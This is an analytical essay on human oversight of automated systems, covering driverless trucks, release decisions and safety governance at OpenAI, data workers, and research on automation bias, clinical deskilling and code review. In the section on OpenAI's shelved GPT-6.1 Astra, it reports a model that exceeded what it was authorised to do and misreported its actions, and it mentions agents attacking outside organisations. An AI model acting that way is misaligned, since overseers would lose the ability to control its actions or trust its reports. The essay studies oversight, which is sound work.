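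Results for driverless cars on city streets are weak evidence of how safe heavy trucks will be on motorways. American trucks are involved in about 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive roughly 170 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Aurora, one of the leading companies, had driven about 100,000 miles without a driver by October 2025. Less serious crashes are more common and will provide evidence sooner, but for now neither the companies nor the union has enough data to show whether driverless trucks are involved in more or fewer fatal crashes.

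Crash rates also leave out some of the problems autonomous vehicles cause. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have delayed emergency crews, worsened traffic jams and driven through construction zones. The bill, from Representative Kevin Mullin, would set standard procedures for such encounters. It addresses the problem directly, whereas a rule requiring a driver would work only if the driver was paying attention and could take control. In Uber's fatal crash, the safety driver was aboard but neither paid attention nor took control.

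Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat though no law required it. In May 2025, soon after Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for someone in the seat because some parts of the vehicle were prototypes. Aurora agreed, but maintained that the truck could operate safely without the observer. Paccar, which had a reputation to protect, thus obtained the human presence that the Teamsters had failed to get from California's governor.

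Unions and legislators have begun to focus on the people who supervise autonomous vehicles remotely. Waymo's remote assistants provide guidance when a car's software cannot determine what to do, though the company says they do not drive the car. In 2026 Waymo told a Senate hearing that some of them worked in the Philippines. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill in Washington, DC, that would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set how many vehicles each may oversee and require them to hold a driving licence. The revised version of 9 November would also limit each company to 200 vehicles and give rideshare drivers, and contractors who maintain the vehicles, the right to bargain collectively.

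The limits on hours and on vehicles per operator would directly address fatigue and overload, whoever does the work. A driving licence is a weaker test of ability, since it shows that someone can drive a car, not that they can diagnose an autonomous car's problem through a camera. Collective bargaining concerns workers' power, but it could also help safety indirectly, because workers with a union can complain about an impossible workload with less fear of losing their jobs.

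The bills requiring an operator aboard the vehicle mostly protect an existing occupation. They guarantee someone who knows trucks, but that person would become a monitor, and their driving skills would fade with disuse. Politics will probably decide the outcome as much as safety data will. DiFeliciantonio (2026) notes in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that California's next governor will have to weigh labour's concerns against a priority of the technology industry. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that other states are writing their own rules amid public wariness.

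### Who can stop a release at an AI company

The people who test a new AI model before its release usually work for the company that wants to sell it. They need no licence, and few belong to a union. Their influence depends on their position in the company.

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately.

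The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it became public the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Safety tests changed a major commercial plan at short notice, which would be unlikely in a company that ignored its safety staff.

This was also a relatively easy case for the safety staff to win. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as dangerous. OpenAI's agents had already attacked outside organisations, so another failure could have frightened customers and investors. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it was delaying the work more than abandoning it. A model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted would be a harder test of their standing.

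#### Formal authority

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides whether a model that might cause severe harm is safe enough to release.

| Group | Role in a release |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the evidence and recommends what to do |
| Chief executive, or a person he designates | Accepts the remaining risk and makes the final decision |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions and can demand information |
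| Board of directors | Can reverse a decision |

The company's leaders appoint the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". Its members may be excellent judges of risk, but any who repeatedly block popular products still depend on those leaders for reappointment.

The board's committee is more independent. Its four members, led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, have the authority to halt a release, according to the Associated Press (2025). They still rely heavily on what the company's staff tell them. They also have reason to remember that in November 2023 an earlier board had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but lacked the standing to make the decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within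 five days.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets American and European legal requirements. The advisory group and the heads of safety and preparedness can propose changes to the rules, as can the general counsel, the compliance chief and other executives. The legal department runs the process, and the company "may" consult outside experts. Lawyers are a reasonable choice to manage legal compliance, but they are less likely to notice that a test is measuring the wrong thing.

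#### Safety staff and product teams

The standing of safety staff depends partly on resources, and computing power is what researchers at companies like OpenAI most need and compete for. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported the next year, citing unnamed people, that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though he had just lost a long internal argument, so his account is one-sided.

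A similar dispute arose in 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took over particular subjects. IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, adds that the team's former head would now study self-improving AI and that an earlier head of safety had recently left.

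Dividing the work may put specialists closer to the engineers whose models they test. It could also mean that nobody below Jain sees all the risks, and make it easier for a product manager to outrank a specialist. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later suggests that safety staff still had some power after the reorganisation.

Research suggests that such reorganisations are a common difficulty at other technology companies too. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their work was hard to capture in the metrics that managers rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They also took a personal risk when they raised a problem. The study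 covers AI ethics staff rather than people who test for catastrophic risks, who now have more measurable results to show. Jain, for example, could point to two evaluations in which a model had got worse.

AI safety researchers also have their own culture. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces how online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions built a community with shared ideas about which dangers matter most. Many of its members came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. A shared culture can help people stand by a warning their employer would rather ignore, but it can also narrow what they look for, and recruitment through the same networks favours people who already agree. The study analyses the community's institutions and writings, so it cannot show whether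 other recruits would have tested models better.

#### Data workers

Much of the detailed judging of AI output falls to people with little professional standing. Companies pay contractors to label harmful text, rank a model's answers and check whether the model followed instructions. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI to train software to filter such material. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

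These workers oversaw AI in a limited sense, because their judgments helped determine what a system would produce. But they applied rules that others had written and could not stop a release. A data worker may be the first to notice that a model has begun to give a strange kind of answer, but he has no good way to report it if he has only a rating scale and a quota.

Data work has low prestige even within the AI field. The title of Sambasivan and colleagues' 2021 study, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, quotes one of the 53 AI practitioners they interviewed in India, Africa and the United States. Of them, 92 per cent had experienced at least one chain of problems that began with poor data and grew worse later. Air Force drone crews likewise did essential work that brought little credit.

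The pay and prestige of people who oversee AI do not closely match their ability to do it. A safety researcher can design a test that a data worker could not, but a Kenyan reviewer may be much better able to recognise a threat in Swahili. Companies could use that knowledge by giving reviewers a way to raise problems, much as airlines encourage junior crew to speak up, and by telling them what happened next.

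#### Assessors from outside

In November 2026, OpenAI also announced that the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cool-off periods and publishing findings. These rules matter because the field is small, and evaluators may later want jobs at the company they assess.

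The assessors have expertise and do not depend on OpenAI for promotion. But their job is only to evaluate, and they need the company's cooperation to get access. Jackson argues that governments should assess new models and decide whether companies may release them, because even a well-meaning developer has strong financial reasons to proceed. A government with that power would not lose sales by refusing a release, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts and would face political pressure to keep up with foreign competitors.

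### Should a profession control the work?

The best argument for professional control is that licensed professionals combine expertise, personal liability and independence from their employers. Doctors and airline captains have passed exams that their employers did not write. They can lose their licences for a serious lapse, which gives them a personal reason to refuse a dangerous order. If one refuses, the employer needs another licensed person willing to take the same risk. An AI company can overrule a safety researcher or give the decision to someone else without facing this obstacle.

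The argument is weakest on expertise. An exam needs an agreed body of knowledge, and methods for testing AI change within months. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it by the time the boards announced they would discontinue it. Few employers or laws required the licence, so the low demand does not prove that the exam was bad. A compulsory licence for AI overseers would attract more candidates, but the field's current leaders would probably write the exam. They could exclude capable outsiders, including experienced data workers, and require candidates to share their view of the risks.

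Liability can also backfire. A reviewer who could lose their career over a bad approval may review more carefully, or may reject anything unusual. And if a company needs a reviewer's signature more than their judgment, it can hire someone to sign and take the blame, which is the arrangement Elish warned about.

Professional standing does not guarantee independence either. The FAA had authorised some of Boeing's engineers to approve parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf, but Boeing still employed them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 survey cited in the House committee's report on the 737 MAX, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

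Professional control can still help AI companies most by giving their safety staff independence, because these staff already have expertise but little protection. Some protection does not require a licence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids large developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a catastrophic danger. This makes it safer for them to warn the authorities, but it gives them no power to hold back a release.

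## How status and identity affect the checking of AI's work

People must notice a dangerous fault before legal protection can help them report it. Overseers who have the knowledge, practice, time and standing to overrule a machine can still miss its errors because of how their profession regards AI. People who fear for their reputation may hide that AI did the work, so the person checking it doesn't know what to look for. Experts may trust AI's advice too much or too little, and those who rely on it every day may lose the skill they need to judge it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and software.

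### What colleagues think of people who use AI

For *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read about a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. Some read that the doctor used no generative AI, some that the doctor used it only to verify a decision, and some that the doctor used it as the main tool for deciding on treatment. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 without AI, 4.99 with AI as a check and 3.79 with AI as the main tool. They still thought AI could make assessments more accurate.

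A colleague could reasonably wonder whether a doctor who lets AI decide can decide alone, so the lowest rating isn't necessarily prejudice. The lower rating for a doctor who only checks a decision is harder to justify. The participants were volunteers from one hospital system, and they answered in the summer of 2024, so attitudes may have changed since. Patients seem to share the suspicion. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 American adults rated doctors who used AI slightly less competent, even if the doctors used it only for administration.

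Studies of software engineers have produced conflicting results. Gai and colleagues showed 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company the same code and varied whether they were told its author had used AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports that reviewers rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average if they believed AI had helped, and that the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Dataconomy's *fear of judgment deters women from ai tools* (2025) gives the scores as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it on an 11-point scale.

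*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no such penalty among 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels describing the author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label made no detectable difference, and the result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in China. However, engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label said a junior colleague had written it.

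The most likely explanation is that 98 per cent of the Microsoft engineers themselves used AI to write code. In the Chinese company, only 41 per cent of the reviewers had adopted it, and almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not. But the Microsoft label was part of a short message that some participants may have overlooked, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed it.

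Office workers face a similar penalty. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites experiments by Reif and colleagues in which people judged AI users less competent and less motivated. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on tasks from analytics to creative writing and found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology.

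These experiments measure opinions. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether fear of such opinions changes how people work. He hired 450 American freelancers to categorize images. They chose a category, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator would help decide on further work. Almog told some freelancers that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

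Workers whose reliance on AI was visible switched to its advice in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent for the other workers, and their accuracy was 76.4 per cent rather than 79.1. They knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task. They mainly feared looking unsure of their own judgment, and this fear was realistic. When Almog had returning workers rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

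Employers who want to detect automation bias could record how often each overseer agrees with the AI, but overseers who know about the record may reject good advice to look independent. The evidence comes from a short, simple task, and a doctor or engineer with more at stake could react differently.

### Hidden use

Almog's freelancers could not hide how often they followed the AI, so they followed it less. When AI leaves no visible trace, workers can keep using it without telling anyone. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites earlier research in which many workers chose to hide their AI use. Freelancers have a particular reason to hide it because public ratings affect whether they get more work.

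Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues, who found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little depended on the answer. People probably have stronger reasons to hide AI use from a manager than from researchers. The study did not measure how often reviewers missed an error because nobody told them AI had done the work. A company could get closer to that figure by comparing the logs of its AI tools with what employees declare.

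Reviewers benefit from knowing that AI was used because its mistakes differ from a person's. A human author rarely cites an article that does not exist, so an editor who believes a person wrote a report may not look up the references. In software, AI tends to write new code where a person would reuse existing code. But even an honest programmer may struggle to say which parts are the AI's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that the finished code can mix AI output with a person's prompts, edits and tests.

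Disclosure also does little good if reviewers don't know how to use it. The eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) labelled some human-written code as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it more closely.

### Experts who trust AI too much or too little

Doctors sometimes accept bad advice from AI and sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. Accepting bad advice is easier to study because researchers can plant it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers fell from 82 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 45 per cent when it was wrong.

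Other studies have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which more advanced trainees had about a tenth of the odds of being misled. But that experiment involved only about 20 trainee doctors, who worked from written descriptions instead of images.

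The evidence on whether doctors reject good advice is harder to interpret. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected a better answer from the model, but others may have asked it a poor question and never seen one.

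Professionals outside medicine also underuse helpful AI advice. Almog cites field studies of radiology, hiring and pretrial courts in which people would have made better decisions if they had used the AI's recommendations more effectively. Researchers usually attribute this to overconfidence.

It is not clear that senior people reject good advice more often than junior people do. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. The specialists may have dismissed the suggestions or already thought of them. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared 42 intermediate and senior doctors and found no significant difference in how much AI helped the two groups, but the study was too small to rule one out.

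None of these studies tests whether doctors who feel that AI threatens their profession make more mistakes with it, because the studies classify doctors by experience and not by how threatened they feel. Researchers could ask doctors how much they fear for their profession, then show them a mix of right and wrong AI advice. If a sense of threat causes blanket rejection, the most worried doctors should reject more of both kinds. If they reject more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice, their suspicion is making them better overseers.

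### Endoscopists working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything suspicious. The adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds adenomas, is a standard measure of skill because patients of doctors with higher rates develop fewer cancers later.

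Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence of deskilling in 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures to 22.4 per cent of 648. If the fall was real, these doctors were missing adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand when they worked without AI.

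The main objection is that the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season or another change at the clinics may have affected the results. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they no longer had it. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

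| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial would also have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

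The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors no longer have AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box might search less actively on a day without it, but recover the habit within a few weeks. That would be a milder problem than a permanent loss of skill, but still serious for a hospital whose AI occasionally breaks down.

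Two other studies are more reassuring, but their evidence is weaker. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unassisted detection held steady over the three years after AI was introduced, but doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but they compared only six doctors.

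### How people review AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. One or more colleagues read those lines, look at the problem they are meant to solve and check that automated tests cover the change. The reviewers can comment or ask for revisions, and once they approve the change, it becomes part of the software.

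Code reviewers do more than look for errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15 per cent of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. Reviewers also suggest clearer ways to write code, and they learn how the software is changing. If AI takes over reviewing, a team loses some of that shared knowledge even if the AI catches just as many errors.

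The amount of code to review has grown much faster than the number of people reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 AI had written about 90 per cent of the code changes. The number of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

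| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

This happened mostly because reviewers had too much to read. Distrust of AI, or excessive trust in it, does not explain it well. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received slightly more comments. Programmers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but that measure misses security flaws and other problems that take longer to appear.

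Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that 61 per cent had no review at all, though many of those came from projects that may review little of anything. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, a person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of each. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2 per cent on human-written changes.

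Reviewers also miss many of the faults in the code they read. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and gave the programs to 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. In a typical review, the developer found half of the planted faults. Starting from an AI-written review did not raise that figure, because reviewers concentrated on the places the AI had flagged and found few other planted faults. The AI was an early version of GPT-4, which found 42 per cent of the faults by itself. Current models would probably find more, but reviewers may still concentrate on the places the AI flags.

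Confidence is a poor guide to whether a review has worked. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily found faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed its tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many had run general checks that could not have revealed the error.

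Polished code may also make reviewers less suspicious. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI-written changes were nearly twice as redundant as human-written ones, yet reviewers expressed fewer negative emotions about them. They may have overlooked the duplication or not minded it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code, so reviewers don't always accept it without scrutiny.

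### How many errors get through

The number of errors that get past review depends on the volume of changes, the share that contain errors, the share that people review properly and the share of errors those reviewers catch:

errors that get through = changes × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes a month and one in ten contains a serious error. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives a catch rate of 50 per cent. The growth in volume and the share of changes that receive a human comment come from the company that He and colleagues studied. For simplicity, assume that reviewers catch no errors in changes they approve without comment.

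| Situation | Changes | Errors | Share reviewed with comments | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 200 | 39% | 39 | 161 |
| More changes, same review | 6,200 | 620 | 39% | 121 | 499 |
| More changes, less review | 6,200 | 620 | 21% | 65 | 555 |
| More changes, all reviewed | 6,200 | 620 | 100% | 310 | 310 |

Most of the increase comes from the extra changes, which add 338 errors a month, while less thorough review adds 56. Even if reviewers checked every change properly, almost twice as many errors would get through as before. To get back to 161, the company would have to catch 74 per cent of all errors, more than a typical reviewer in the experiment caught on a short program with no deadline.

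Automated review helps. If an AI reviewer examined 84 per cent of the changes and caught 42 per cent of their errors, and people then caught the same share of the remainder as in the third row, about 359 errors would get through. That figure is probably too low, since people and AI may miss the same errors. The company could also use AI that makes fewer errors. If AI made serious errors in fewer than 3 per cent of changes instead of 10 per cent, even the thin review in the third row would let through no more errors than before. The 10 per cent error rate is invented, so the totals are only illustrative, but the comparison between rows would be the same for any constant rate.

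### How programmers see their own work

Coding agents now build new features as well as write tests and documentation, but programmers, like pilots, would rather give a machine their chores than the tasks they prize. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) cites a survey of 481 programmers who most wanted AI to write tests and text such as documentation. They were least willing to give up building new features, which they enjoyed most.

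Mali and colleagues surveyed 48 people, mostly software engineers, about programming with and without AI. Respondents said that with AI they concentrated less deeply, had less control over the design and had fewer technical conversations with colleagues. People with at least five years' experience, who had learned to program before these tools existed, perceived larger changes. The sample was small, and respondents volunteered through online forums and university emails, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Having fewer technical conversations could weaken oversight, because colleagues who discuss a design are better prepared to spot mistakes in it.

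Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. Some felt that AI was taking over the craft that had made them engineers. Others worried about being accountable for code they had not written and did not fully understand. Few opposed AI itself. Some redefined their role to fit the new work, while others deliberately kept up their own skills.

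Anxiety about accountability or pride in the craft could make reviewers read code more carefully, but either could make them less careful if the company rewards only speed. The interviews show how people at one company felt, but not whether the anxious or proud ones caught more errors.

### Remedies

A rule that everyone must disclose AI use seems most likely to work where AI use is already normal. Butler and colleagues detected no harm to authors who disclosed it at Microsoft. In a workplace where half the staff avoid AI, the same rule could damage the reputations of those who obey it, and women and older workers might suffer most. Reassurance may not be enough, since freelancers in Almog's study still avoided the AI's advice after being told that the evaluator knew about their strong track records. Among clinicians in Yang and colleagues' study, describing AI as a way to verify a decision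 reduced the penalty for using it by about half, but did not remove it.

Companies could also hide the author's job title from reviewers. Microsoft engineers rated identical code higher when they thought a senior colleague had written it, so they may also give a senior colleague's AI-written code too much credit. However, the author's title did not affect how many comments the engineers wrote, so hiding it might make ratings fairer without helping reviewers find more errors.

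Another kind of blind review withholds the AI's opinion until the reviewer has formed one. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order because their reviewers' attention narrowed after seeing the AI's comments. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar for doctors, who may find it harder to consider other diagnoses once AI has proposed one. Neither group tested the sequence directly. Forming an opinion first would take time, but starting from the AI's review did not save time in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without it and 56 with it, though the difference could have been chance.

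Regular practice without AI is an old remedy for skill loss. Bainbridge recommended a version for plant operators in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. The Norwegian endoscopists offer some support, since their detection rates were about the same after months of AI use as before. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to a regular day without AI and compare the groups on unassisted colonoscopies a year later.

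Showing people more about an AI's work has not reliably helped them check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Explanations from medical AI do not reliably protect doctors from its wrong recommendations, and sometimes make doctors trust those recommendations more. For software, more thorough automated tests look more promising, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were good at finding faults once a test had failed. But if the same AI writes the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

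*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes planting known errors in an AI's output and counting how many the overseer catches. This would let an employer measure the catch rate directly, without penalising anyone for agreeing with the AI when it is right. The estimate is imprecise unless many errors are planted. A reviewer who catches 20 of 40 could have a true catch rate between about 35 and 65 per cent, so the method is better for judging a team over several months than one person over a week. The employer must also ensure that someone removes every planted error the reviewers miss.
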